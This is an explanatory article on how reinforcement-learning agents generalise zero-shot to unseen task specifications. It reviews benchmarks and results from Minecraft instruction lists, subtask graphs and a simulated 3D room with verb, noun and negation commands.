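# Zero-shot generalisation to unseen task specifications in multi-task reinforcement learning, and how it is evaluated

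## What it means to carry out a task never seen in training

Zero-shot generalisation to unseen task specifications is the ability of one trained policy to carry out tasks whose descriptions it never received in training. A policy is the part of an artificial agent that chooses its actions, and a task specification is the task description it takes as input. The description may be an English sentence, as in early deep-learning experiments set in a Minecraft world. It may also be a formula of temporal logic, which states what must happen and in what order, or a function that awards points. A household robot that has learned to bring cups and to wash plates generalises in this sense if it washes a cup correctly the first time someone asks. This ability is studied in multi-task reinforcement learning, where agents learn many tasks by trial and error.

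### Reinforcement learning with a single task

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the current state s of its environment and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r. For the robot, the state might be the position of its arm and of every object in the kitchen, an action might be a small movement of the arm, and the reward might be 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 at all other steps. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

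The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cup that arrives at step 10 contributes about 0.35 to the return, and one that arrives at step 20 about 0.12, so a faster robot earns a higher return. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy, today usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to maximise its expected return. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to try actions and learn only from the rewards.

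The formal model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A robot with a single camera sees only part of the state, so its policy works from observations and may need a memory.

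A Markov decision process (MDP) has one reward function. If the task changes from bringing a cup to bringing a plate, the reward function changes too, but a policy trained to bring cups has no input that could specify the new task.

### One policy for many tasks

A task-conditioned policy has that input. It takes the form π(a | s, g), where g is the task specification, and it chooses actions from the state and the specification together. Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, write the aim of training as the expected return averaged over a distribution of tasks P(g):

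maximise ∫ P(g) J(π, g) dg

Here J(π, g) is the expected return of the policy π on the task g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes training in episodes, each of which begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The goal stays the same throughout the episode. At every step, the policy receives the state and the goal, and the reward comes from that goal's reward function.

For evaluation, Sohn and colleagues divide the possible tasks into training and test sets that share no tasks. They specify each task as a graph of subtasks, with a reward for each subtask and the dependencies between them. Their motivating example is a household robot that has an hour to make a meal. It has to slice the bread before toasting it, and it cannot make both an omelette and an egg sandwich from one remaining egg. The graph does not list the steps to take, so the policy has to work out a good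 order for a graph it has never seen.

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network V(s, g) to estimate the expected return from any state s for any goal g. Earlier systems had learned a separate estimate for every goal. In a small four-room maze, a network trained only on goals in three of the rooms could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

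Zero-shot transfer to a new task depends on a shared representation that gives similar tasks similar descriptions, so that a network can interpolate from the tasks it was trained on. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, identify this interpolation as the basis for generalising from a task description. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that if each task has only an arbitrary label, such as "task 17", generalising to a label absent from training may be impossible, because nothing in the label relates the new task to the old ones.

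### New tasks and new surroundings

The usual formal setting for this problem is the contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a set of MDPs that share their states and actions, with a context that selects one of them and stays fixed during an episode. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device.

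Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their definition of the problem on this model. In their version the context can affect the reward function, the transition probabilities, the starting states and what the agent observes. Only the set of actions is the same throughout. A zero-shot policy transfer problem then consists of a contextual MDP 𝓜 with a set of contexts C, a set of training contexts C_train and a set of test contexts C_test, both drawn from C. The learner may take a fixed number of steps in the training contexts. It has to produce the policy with the highest expected return on the test contexts:

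J(π) = R(π, 𝓜|C_test)

R is the policy's expected return in each context, averaged over the contexts in the set. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines the level. Under the standard protocol, the policy trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and is then scored on the full distribution of levels. That distribution includes the 200 training levels, so the separation between training and test is looser than Sohn and colleagues require.

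A context includes more than a task specification. Suppose a robot was trained on "bring the cup" in one kitchen. The same command in an unfamiliar kitchen is a new context, and so is "wash the cup" in the original kitchen, but only "wash the cup" is a new specification. Researchers have studied new surroundings far more than new tasks. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state (for instance the layout of a level), 29 vary what the agent observes, 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. None varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra design work, since whoever builds an environment with changing rewards must also decide how to tell the policy which reward applies. Much of the literature on zero-shot generalisation up to 2021 is therefore weak evidence about unseen specifications. When a benchmark changes both the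 command and the room, a low score could be due to either change.

For robotics, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) divides changes to a base task more finely. A change is visual if the robot's initial camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently, and it can be more than one of these. Replacing "pick up the carrot" with "pick up carrot" is only semantic. Replacing "pick bottle" with "rotate bottle" is semantic and behavioural, and replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three. A heavier bottle that looks the same is only behavioural. New wording does not always make a new task, so a test made up of paraphrases measures whether the policy understands language while requiring only movements seen in training.

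A task kept out of training can still be familiar to the agent. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) separate test tasks whose starting states the agent could have reached during training from those it could not. An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will solve every reachable test task. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for this, since a policy that had completely overfitted to the reachable states would also get a perfect score. Their tasks differ only in the starting state, but the same problem seems to apply to tasks given as commands. A robot that trained on "make tea" has filled the kettle many times. If "fill the kettle" is a new command, the robot needs no new skill, but it still has to connect the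 command to the right part of what it already does.

### What "zero-shot" rules out

In a zero-shot test, the policy must act on a new specification with its weights frozen and without demonstrations or practice episodes of the task. This rules out fine-tuning, which updates the weights by training on the new task, and few-shot adaptation, which allows a few demonstrations or attempts before scoring begins.

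Meta-reinforcement learning aims to train agents that adapt quickly. Beck and colleagues illustrate it with a robot chef that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. Instead of training the robot in one kitchen and fine-tuning it after delivery, meta-reinforcement learning would train it across many kitchens so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. In their notation, the number of shots, K, is the number of exploratory episodes the agent gets before its return starts to count. Setting K to 0 does not by itself produce a zero-shot test in the sense used above, because a trial may still contain several episodes, and the agent can use what it learns in earlier episodes in later ones.

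Zero-shot execution requires more than frozen weights, because an agent can also learn from earlier attempts through its memory. MAML learns initial weights that a few training updates can adapt well to a new task, so its weights change at test time. RL² keeps its weights fixed at test time but carries the memory of a recurrent network from one episode to the next, so an RL² agent on its fifth attempt at a task has already had four practice runs.

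A meta-learning agent usually has to discover from its rewards which task it faces, whereas a task-conditioned policy has the specification from the start. For this reason, Beck and colleagues describe generalisation to new tasks in multi-task reinforcement learning as always zero-shot. They consider it the easier problem on the whole, since the policy doesn't have to explore to identify the task. But if the specification is uninformative, a task-conditioned policy cannot learn the task from experience the way a meta-learning agent can.

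Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as zero-shot. Kirk and colleagues permit any adaptation within a single test episode, so a robot may notice a slippery floor and slow down. They even include a method that updates the policy's internal representations during the test episode, which a requirement of frozen weights would exclude. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) are stricter about computation in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with tasks given as reward functions. They exclude planning as well as fine-tuning because, in their view, both produce behaviour that the trained system did not already contain. Fine-tuning gets it from new data, and planning works it out using something like a model of the world.

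Under the strictest version of Di Ventura and colleagues' definition, which they call instant extraction, the computation needed to obtain a policy for a new task does not grow with the number of behaviours the system has stored. A system that searches its stored policies for the best one fails this criterion, even though it creates no new policy, and Di Ventura and colleagues place such cases in a "fuzzy region". Two systems can therefore both be reported as zero-shot even if one does far more computation than the other between receiving the specification and taking its first action.

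### Ways in which a specification can be new

"Unseen" covers several kinds of novelty, and they are not equally hard. The table gives one example of each for a household robot.

| What is new | Commands in training | Held-out command |
|---|---|---|
| The combination of known parts | "Wash the plate", "bring the plate", "bring the cup" | "Wash the cup" |
| The length of the sequence | Lists of up to three chores | A list of eight chores |
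| The value of a number | "Lay the table for two", "lay the table for four" | "Lay the table for seven" |
| A logical operator on a known word | "Bring a mug", "bring something that is not a plate" | "Bring something that is not a mug" |
| The symbol | Commands about cups, plates and bowls | "Bring the colander" |
| The kind of behaviour | "Open the door", "open the drawer", "bring the jar" | "Open the jar", which has a screw lid |

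Kirk and colleagues borrow names for two of these from research on language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, and productivity is the ability to handle lengths greater than those seen in training (called length generalisation when the specification is what gets longer). They also list substitutivity, the ability to cope with synonyms, which corresponds to the paraphrases in the robot taxonomy.

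When a task contains a new number, it matters most whether that number lies inside or outside the range covered in training. Laying the table for three after practising with two and four is interpolation, and laying it for seven is extrapolation. A similar distinction applies to new combinations of values. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulator in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that the policy has met separately but never together. This is harder than if the two had sometimes varied together in training, because the policy has no examples of both changing at once. The same should hold for verbs and nouns. A robot that has practised washing forty kinds of object should be much better prepared to wash its first cup than one that has washed only plates.

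Kirk and colleagues rank these cases roughly by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered scale is the easiest, followed by unseen combinations of values that have no order, such as colours or object names. Extrapolation along an ordered scale is harder, and an entirely new value with no order, such as the colander, is the hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to get this last case right. The policy would need knowledge from elsewhere, perhaps from related environments or from assumptions built into the network. For a new word, a representation learned from large amounts of text could supply that knowledge.

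The fourth room in Schaul and colleagues' maze fits this account. Its goals lay outside the region covered by the training goals, but each goal was a state described by the same features as any other, and training had already included the fourth room's states as starting points.

A command made of familiar words can still be hard to carry out, as the last row of the table shows. "Open the jar" is a new combination of a known verb and a known noun, just like "wash the cup", but it requires a twisting movement that the robot has never made. Logical operators cause a different problem. "Not a mug" is also formally a new combination, but "not" reverses what "mug" contributes, so a policy with a strong tendency to go towards mugs will do the opposite of what the command requires. An operator that never occurred in training would pose the same difficulties as any other new symbol.

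To test for one of these kinds, an experimenter has to control what goes into the training set. When levels are generated from random seeds, the experimenter can choose little more than how many to train on, and cannot easily tell whether a test level contains a new combination or a familiar one in a different place. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that generate the background detail at random but let the experimenter control the factors of interest.

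### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the policy's average performance on the training tasks minus its average performance on the held-out tasks:

GenGap(π) = R(π, 𝓜|C_train) − R(π, 𝓜|C_test)

A generalisation gap often comes from accidental regularities in the training tasks. Weltevrede and colleagues built a small cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks had its own starting position and background colour, so along the best routes the colour alone determined the right move. An agent trained with a standard algorithm did not generalise to new background colours. A second agent, which explored at the start of each training episode before pursuing the goal, saw the same colours in many more positions and generalised better to new ones. Commands can create such regularities too. If every training command that mentions a plate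 also involves the sink, the policy may go to the sink whenever it receives the word "plate".

The gap between a policy's average return on training tasks and on held-out tasks can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the return is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so that average return is the success rate. A policy that completes 90% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks has a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A policy that picks its actions at random and completes 2% of each has a gap of 0, although it completes far fewer held-out tasks. The gap can also vanish for a policy that generalises badly if the held-out tasks are easier than the training tasks. If the two sets use different reward scales, the size of the gap may mean very little.

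The gap between training and test performance may still be worth reporting. Reinforcement-learning benchmark tasks are often unlike the tasks people eventually want the algorithms for, so a high test score may not carry over. Kirk and colleagues compare an algorithm that has a higher test score and a large gap with one that has a lower test score and a small gap. The second may be the safer choice in a new setting, because its performance there is less likely to fall far below its performance in training.

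They nevertheless put test performance first. A useless policy can have a small gap, and they doubt that any single number could measure progress across so many different problems, some of which may even conflict. They recommend reporting performance on benchmarks built for a specific kind of difficulty and using the gap as a supplement, either to separate algorithms with nearly equal test scores or where a user cares more about avoiding surprises than about the highest average.

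## Instruction lists in a Minecraft world

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh et al., 2017) tests an agent in a Minecraft world on lists of short commands, such as "visit cat" and "pick up 2 pig", which it must complete in order. The tests include commands the agent had never practised and lists five times as long as any in training.

An earlier study, *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016), had tested new sequences of familiar steps. It described each task in a two-dimensional crafting game by a policy sketch, a short sequence of named steps. The sketches for making planks and for making sticks both begin with "get wood" and continue at a crafting station. The agent learned a separate small network for each step name. Each network ran until it output a stop action, and then the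 next network in the sketch ran. The agent had no information about what the names meant and received a reward only at the end of the task.

Andreas and colleagues withheld two four-step tasks and then gave the agent their sketches. It completed them in 77% of attempts, compared with 89% across all tasks when it trained on the full set. A single network that received the whole sketch as input succeeded in 49% of attempts in training and 1% on the held-out tasks. Two tasks are a small sample, and both were among the longer ones, so the fall from 89% to 77% may be due as much to length as to novelty. The agent would also have no network to carry out a step with a new name. To handle unpractised steps, Oh and colleagues needed one network that takes a description of the step as input.

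### The world and the two stages of training

The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image. It can look in four directions, move forward or back, pick up the object in front of it, transform that object into ice, or do nothing. The world contains pigs, sheep, horses, cats, boxes, ice and robots called greenbots, and its layout changes every episode.

In the first stage, Oh and colleagues trained a skill network that takes a verb and an object as category labels, such as [Pick up, Pig]. At every step, the network outputs an action and a probability that the task is finished. They trained a separate teacher policy for each training task, trained the skill network to imitate the teachers, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and correctly predicts throughout the episode whether the task is finished.

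In the second stage, they froze the skill network and trained a controller on top of it. The controller reads the list of commands, selects a verb and an object for the skill network, and determines when to move to the next command.

### The analogy-making loss

The skill network converts each verb–object pair g into a vector φ(g), called its embedding, which sets some of the weights that process the image. Ordinary training gives the network no reason to put the embedding of an unpractised pair anywhere useful. The analogy-making loss is an additional training objective that does this. It starts from analogies such as

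[Visit, X] : [Visit, Y] :: [Pick up, X] : [Pick up, Y]

which means that visiting X is to visiting Y as picking up X is to picking up Y. For the embeddings, this becomes a requirement that two differences match:

φ(Visit, X) − φ(Visit, Y) ≈ φ(Pick up, X) − φ(Pick up, Y)

If the agent has practised every pair except [Pick up, Y], rearranging gives the place where the missing embedding should go:

φ(Pick up, Y) ≈ φ(Pick up, X) + φ(Visit, Y) − φ(Visit, X)

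Suppose X is a pig, Y is a sheep and embeddings have only two dimensions. If "visit pig" is at (0, 0), "pick up pig" at (4, 0) and "visit sheep" at (0, 4), then "pick up sheep" should be at (4, 4), the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

Writing Δ(A, B) for φ(A) − φ(B), the loss has three terms, each averaged over sampled tasks:

- L_sim = ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖², for analogies that hold
- L_dis = max(0, τ − ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖)², for analogies that do not hold
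- L_diff = max(0, τ − ‖Δ(A, B)‖)², for any two different tasks

On its own, L_sim would fall to zero if every task had the same embedding. L_diff prevents this by penalising any two tasks whose embeddings are closer than a threshold τ, which Oh and colleagues set to 3. L_dis separates embedding differences that should not match, such as [Visit, X] : [Visit, Y] and [Transform, X] : [Pick up, Y], where only the second pair changes the verb. Oh and colleagues add a weighted sum of the three terms to the reinforcement-learning objective.

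The loss needs only task labels, not experience of carrying out the tasks, so Oh and colleagues could also apply it to held-out tasks. Several of the analogies they list contain a held-out command or number. The agent never practised the held-out tasks, but their descriptions helped to shape its embeddings during training, so on a strict reading the specifications were not entirely unseen.

### Three tests of unseen tasks

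Oh and colleagues ran three tests, each with and without the analogy-making loss. Success on the training tasks was at least 97.5% in every case.

| What was new | Tasks in training | Held-out tasks | Unseen success without the loss | Unseen success with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb–object pair | 12 of 18 pairs | The other 6 pairs | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Object for "interact with" | All 18 ordinary pairs, and "interact with" for 4 objects | "Interact with" for 2 objects | 2.2% | 99.7% |
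| Number of repetitions | 1, 3 and 5 | 2, 4, 6 and 7 | 24.9% | 94.5% |

For the test of new pairs, training omitted one of the verbs "visit", "pick up" and "transform" for each of six objects. The agent never practised picking up sheep or horses, transforming pigs or boxes, or visiting cats or greenbots. It learned from the analogies that a verb means the same thing for every object, and applied this to the six unseen pairs. This is a real test of systematicity, although later agents in a simulated room recombined verbs and nouns without a special training loss.

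With numbers, the agent only has to learn when to stop, because the verb and object already determine what to do. The analogies come from arithmetic, such as 1 is to 6 as 2 is to 7. If the embeddings fully satisfied the loss, those for a given verb and object would lie at equal intervals along a line, with 2 halfway between 1 and 3, and 7 as far beyond 5 as 5 is beyond 3. Handling 2 and 4 therefore requires interpolation, while 6 and 7 require extrapolation, which is harder. The single figure of 94.5% doesn't show how well the agent did on 6 and 7.

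The jump from 2.2% to 99.7% is the most striking result and the weakest evidence of generalisation. "Interact with" means "pick up" for sheep, pigs and cats, and "transform" for horses, boxes and greenbots. The agent practised the command on sheep, pigs, horses and boxes, and the test used cats and greenbots. Nothing in its experience could reveal which group a cat belongs to, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation is impossible without this knowledge. They supplied it through the loss, by making analogies only within a group:

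[Visit, Sheep] : [Visit, Cat] :: [Interact with, Sheep] : [Interact with, Cat]

This groups cats with sheep, and a similar analogy groups greenbots with horses. Because there are two groups, the network needs one yes-or-no fact about each held-out object, and the designers provided both facts. The agent had also practised picking up cats and transforming greenbots under their ordinary commands, so it needed no new behaviour. A hand-written rule that replaced "interact with cat" with "pick up cat" should do about as well. The network did generalise its use of embeddings, since it behaved correctly at two points in the embedding space from which it had never acted.

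The low score without the loss also exaggerates the improvement. An agent that picked up both objects would be right half the time, so 2.2% means the network did almost nothing sensible with an untrained embedding. When Oh and colleagues repeated the test in a two-dimensional grid world, the loss raised the score from 43.2% to 99.5%.

They fairly describe the method as a way to inject prior knowledge. Later work on analogies between tasks still relies on people for some of that knowledge. *MAGIK* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) reuses a policy for picking apples to pick oranges by having a generative network redraw the oranges as apples. The agent needs no practice at picking oranges, but people must label the object type in a small number of observations so that the network can learn to make the swap.

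### From four instructions to twenty

For the list experiment, Oh and colleagues added commands to pick up or transform two or three objects of the same type. Combining five objects with seven forms of command gave 35 possible instructions, of which 24 appeared in training. Both numbers appeared in training, so an unseen instruction was again a new combination of familiar parts. The skill network had never been trained on repetition, so the controller had to keep count.

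The agent receives the whole list at the start and gets no signal when it completes an item. It earns 1 for finishing everything in the correct order and loses 0.1 at every step. A box sometimes appears, and transforming it before it disappears earns 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interrupt its current task.

The controller keeps a pointer to its place in the list. At each update, it can move the pointer back one item, forward one item or not at all, and it then chooses the verb and object to send to the skill network. It also learns when to update. Between updates, the skill network continues with its current task.

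Oh and colleagues compared this controller with three alternatives. The flat agent chose basic actions directly, without a skill network. The other two used the skill network but had a fixed rule for updates, either at every step or only after the current task ended. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives these success rates for completing an entire list:

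| Agent | 4 instructions, training | 20 instructions, seen | 20 instructions, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Updates only when a task ends | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Updates at every step | 83% | 23% | 18% |
| Learns when to update | 95% | 75% | 56% |

The flat agent failed mainly because it could not detect when a repeated command was complete, so it learned to move on to the next instruction with a small probability at every step, whatever its progress. The controller that waited for each task to end could not interrupt one when a box appeared, so it learned to look for a box after every task, whether or not there was one, and ran out of time. The controller that updated at every step often abandoned repeated commands too early.

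The fall from 95% to 75% on familiar instructions looks like a failure of length generalisation, but a simple calculation accounts for most of it. A list of twenty is as long as five lists of four. If the agent completes each group of four with probability 0.95, and the groups succeed or fail independently, it should complete all five with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The observed success rate was 0.75. The agent's failure rate per instruction barely changed, from about 1.3% in short lists (1 − 0.95^(1/4)) to about 1.4% in long ones (1 − 0.75^(1/20)).

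The paper's other figures fit the assumption of independence fairly well. If the first failure ends all progress, these per-instruction rates imply that the agent will complete an average of 17.3 seen or 15.0 unseen instructions out of 20, and Oh and colleagues report 18 and 14. The time limit was somewhat more generous in the long test, at 600 steps for twenty instructions compared with 80 for up to four in training, which may hide a small loss of reliability.

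The same calculation separates the effect of new commands from the effect of length. A 56% success rate on lists of twenty unseen instructions implies a failure rate of about 2.9% per instruction, twice the rate for seen ones. At that rate, the agent would complete a list of four about 89% of the time. Unfamiliar commands made the agent less reliable, but most of the drop from 95% to 56% comes from having to complete twenty instructions in a row.

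In a grid-world version of the list experiment, Oh and colleagues' controller performed similarly on seen instructions, with 95.5% success on lists of four and 81.3% on lists of twenty, where the calculation gives 79%. Unseen lists were harder there, at 40.3%. All these success rates are averages over the best ten of twenty training runs, which inflates them.

The flat agent in the grid world failed to generalise to longer lists. It completed 76% of four-item lists. At the same success rate per item, it would have completed about 25% of twenty-item lists, but it completed only 0.1%. It had learned to pick up or transform every object of the named type, even when the command did not include the word "all". This usually did no harm in a short list, but in a long one it removed objects needed for later commands.

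A scoring rule can catch this kind of shortcut without long lists. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) count an instruction as complete only if the agent achieves every goal it names and triggers no other achievements. Their system divides the work similarly, but a language model writes the list of subtasks and a reinforcement-learning agent carries it out. They test paraphrases separately from new combinations of goals, so a failure to understand new wording does not count as a failure to combine known goals.

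Longer tasks also cause problems when the specification is a logical formula. In another Minecraft-like world, *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) found that an earlier compositional method was much more vulnerable to longer tasks.

### Tasks given as graphs

A list fixes the order of the steps, but with the subtask graphs of Sohn and colleagues, the agent chooses the order. The condition for starting a subtask can combine other subtasks with AND, OR and NOT. Lighting a furnace, for example, requires firewood or coal. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in a limited time. At every step, it sees which subtasks it has completed and which it may now start.

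Only the graph was new, since the subtasks were familiar and a pre-trained network carried them out. In the Playground world, Sohn and colleagues generated 500 random graphs for training and 2,000 for testing, some of which were larger than any in training. Their second world, Mining, had 200 training graphs and 440 test graphs. It was a less demanding test because all 640 graphs were parts of a single hand-coded graph, shared the same ten core subtasks and differed only modestly in their rewards.

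The network has one module that processes the graph and another that estimates from the observation how much time each subtask will take. Reinforcement learning from scratch hardly worked, so Sohn and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a hand-designed rule called graph reward propagation. The rule replaces AND and OR with smooth functions, which makes it possible to calculate how much completing each subtask would increase a modified total reward:

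Ũ = rᵀ(x + ẽ) / 2

Here r lists the rewards, x records which subtasks are complete, and ẽ is a smoothed record of which the agent may start. A subtask therefore counts for half its reward once its conditions are met. The gradient of Ũ with respect to x passes credit back from a valuable item to its ingredients, and under this rule the agent favours the subtasks with the largest gradients.

The table gives the Playground results on unseen graphs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. Depth is the number of layers in the graph. The training graphs were the same size as those in the first column.

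| Policy | 13 subtasks, depth 4 | 15 subtasks, depth 4 | 16 subtasks, depth 5 | 16 subtasks, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.527 |
| Hand-designed rule alone | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.623 | 0.424 |
| Greedy choice of the largest immediate reward | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.178 | 0.228 |
| Network without imitation of the rule | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.106 |

Much of the ability to handle new graphs came from the rule, which works on any graph without training. Learning added about 0.1 to the score. On the smallest graphs, roughly half of that gain came from the module that estimates how long tasks take, since the network scored 0.773 without it. As with the analogy-making loss, the designers built in knowledge of how tasks are related, and training used it.

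From the smallest graphs to the deepest, the network's score fell by 36% and the untrained rule's score fell by 41%. The deeper graphs seem to be harder for both, so the network's lower scores do not by themselves show that it generalises badly to larger graphs. Fine-tuning on the smallest test graphs raised its score only from 0.820 to 0.828. In Playground, the network did about as well without any search at test time as a tree search that used some 32,000 simulations.

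A reviewer of the paper by Sohn and colleagues objected that such a graph may be hard to obtain in practice. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) instead has the agent explore a new task for several episodes and infer the graph by observing which subtasks become available. The agent then acts on the inferred graph, but because it first practises on the new task, this is few-shot adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation.

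## Verbs, nouns and negation in a simulated room

Oh and colleagues' agent needed the analogy-making loss to handle unpractised verb–object pairs reliably. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an ordinary network without such a loss to follow commands such as "lift a helicopter" in a simulated 3D room. They then tested it on word combinations it had never practised. Their experiments bear on a dispute about neural networks that goes back to the 1980s.

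### The dispute over systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. A neural network that learns from examples might master one sentence and not the other, because nothing in its design links the two. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that a single network that recombined words correctly would not refute this argument, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could have such abilities. A learning method that reliably produced these abilities would refute it.

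Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni revived the question in 2017 with SCAN, a dataset of simple commands paired with sequences of actions. A network might learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", and then have to translate "jump twice" into two jumps. Standard networks mostly failed such tests, according to *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020). But SCAN has no world to act in, so the network only converts one string of symbols into another.

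Hill and colleagues treat systematicity as a matter of degree, noting that people are not perfectly systematic either. They ask under what conditions a network generalises, and suspect that networks generalised poorly in earlier tests partly because those tests were so bare.

### Lifting and putting

The agent sees the room in first person. A convolutional network processes the image, and a recurrent network processes the command word by word. A second recurrent network, which serves as a memory, combines their outputs and chooses one of 26 actions, such as moving, looking around or gripping an object. No component is designed specifically to handle verbs or nouns. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for carrying out the command on the correct object.

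In the lifting test, each room contained two objects in random positions. To "find" an object, the agent had to come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To "lift" it, the agent had to hold it more than half a metre high for two seconds. The agent was trained to find all 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them, mostly household items such as a mug, a comb and a table lamp. The other twelve were a boat, a bus, a car, a carriage, a helicopter, a keyboard, a plane, a robot, a rocket, a train, a racket and a vase. When Hill and colleagues told it to lift these, it succeeded almost every time. Eight of the twelve are vehicles, a kind of object it had never practised lifting.

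In a variant, the agent practised lifting every object, but only in response to colour commands such as "lift a green object". It learned the objects' names from "find" commands. It could then lift them by name, again with near-perfect accuracy.

The putting test added a bed and a tray. During training, the agent learned to lift all the small objects and to put about twenty of them on the bed or the tray. It only lifted the other ten, which included a teddy, a sponge and a toilet roll. When told to put these ten on the bed or the tray, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The room contained three small objects, so choosing one at random would have succeeded at most a third of the time.

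Both tests combine a known verb with a known noun and require largely familiar movements. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that lifting in their simulator hardly depends on an object's shape. Putting depends on it somewhat more, since the agent must avoid knocking the object against the head of the bed. Among the household examples, both tests are closer to "wash the cup" than to "open the jar".

### "Find something that is not a box"

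Negation was much harder. The room again held two objects, and for both the command "find a box" and its negation, "find a not box", one of them was a box. For "find a box", the agent earned its reward by going to the box and looking at it. For "find a not box", it earned its reward by finding the other object.

The agent trained on the positive command with every object and on the negated command with only some of them. Hill and colleagues varied the number of negated words in training and always tested the agent on the same eight held-out words, which included "teddy", "tennis ball" and "rubber duck".

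| Negated words in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on held-out words | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

An agent that ignored the command and chose between the two objects at random would score 0.50. The agent scored 0.40, so when told to find something that was not a teddy, it went to the teddy more often than to the other object. It must have recognised the word "teddy", because otherwise it would have chosen each object about equally often.

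Hill and colleagues suspect that an agent trained on six negated words learns a separate meaning for each phrase. "Not a book" would then mean "a basketball, a bottle, a candle, a comb or a block", the other five objects in that training set. Such lists are enough for perfect training accuracy, but the agent has none for "not a teddy". The missing list alone would leave the agent guessing, with a score near 0.50. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the positive commands, which taught the agent to go to a teddy whenever it received the word "teddy".

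Memorising a list of pairs becomes less practical as the vocabulary grows. Six words give 30 ordered pairs of a named object and an alternative, while 100 words give 9,900, so a general rule for "not" becomes easier to learn than the list. Training accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.91, which fits this account because memorising had become harder. However, the agent with 100 negated words had also practised positive commands with far more objects, and some of its improvement may come from recognising objects better in general. It was still wrong in 22% of trials.

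The number 100 is not a fixed requirement. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in two grid worlds on commands such as "get something different from mud". Their test rooms held one object that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. Reliable commands pointed to the rewarding object, and deliberately deceptive commands pointed to the penalised one. An agent that follows commands should earn much more under reliable commands than under deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them should earn the same under both.

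With only six objects in the negated training commands, an agent whose visual filters matched the size of the grid squares scored 2.20 on reliable commands and 0.44 on deceptive ones, on a scale where a random walker scores 1. An agent with the type of visual network that Hill and colleagues had used scored 3.52 and 3.49, so it collected objects well but did not respond to "not". With 20 objects, an agent with the same type of network did distinguish the commands, scoring 3.09 and 1.26. Hill and colleagues' agent had done little better than chance with 40 objects. León and colleagues attribute this difference to their use of a validation set. They kept the version of each agent that performed best on a separate group of objects, before it overfitted to the training ones.

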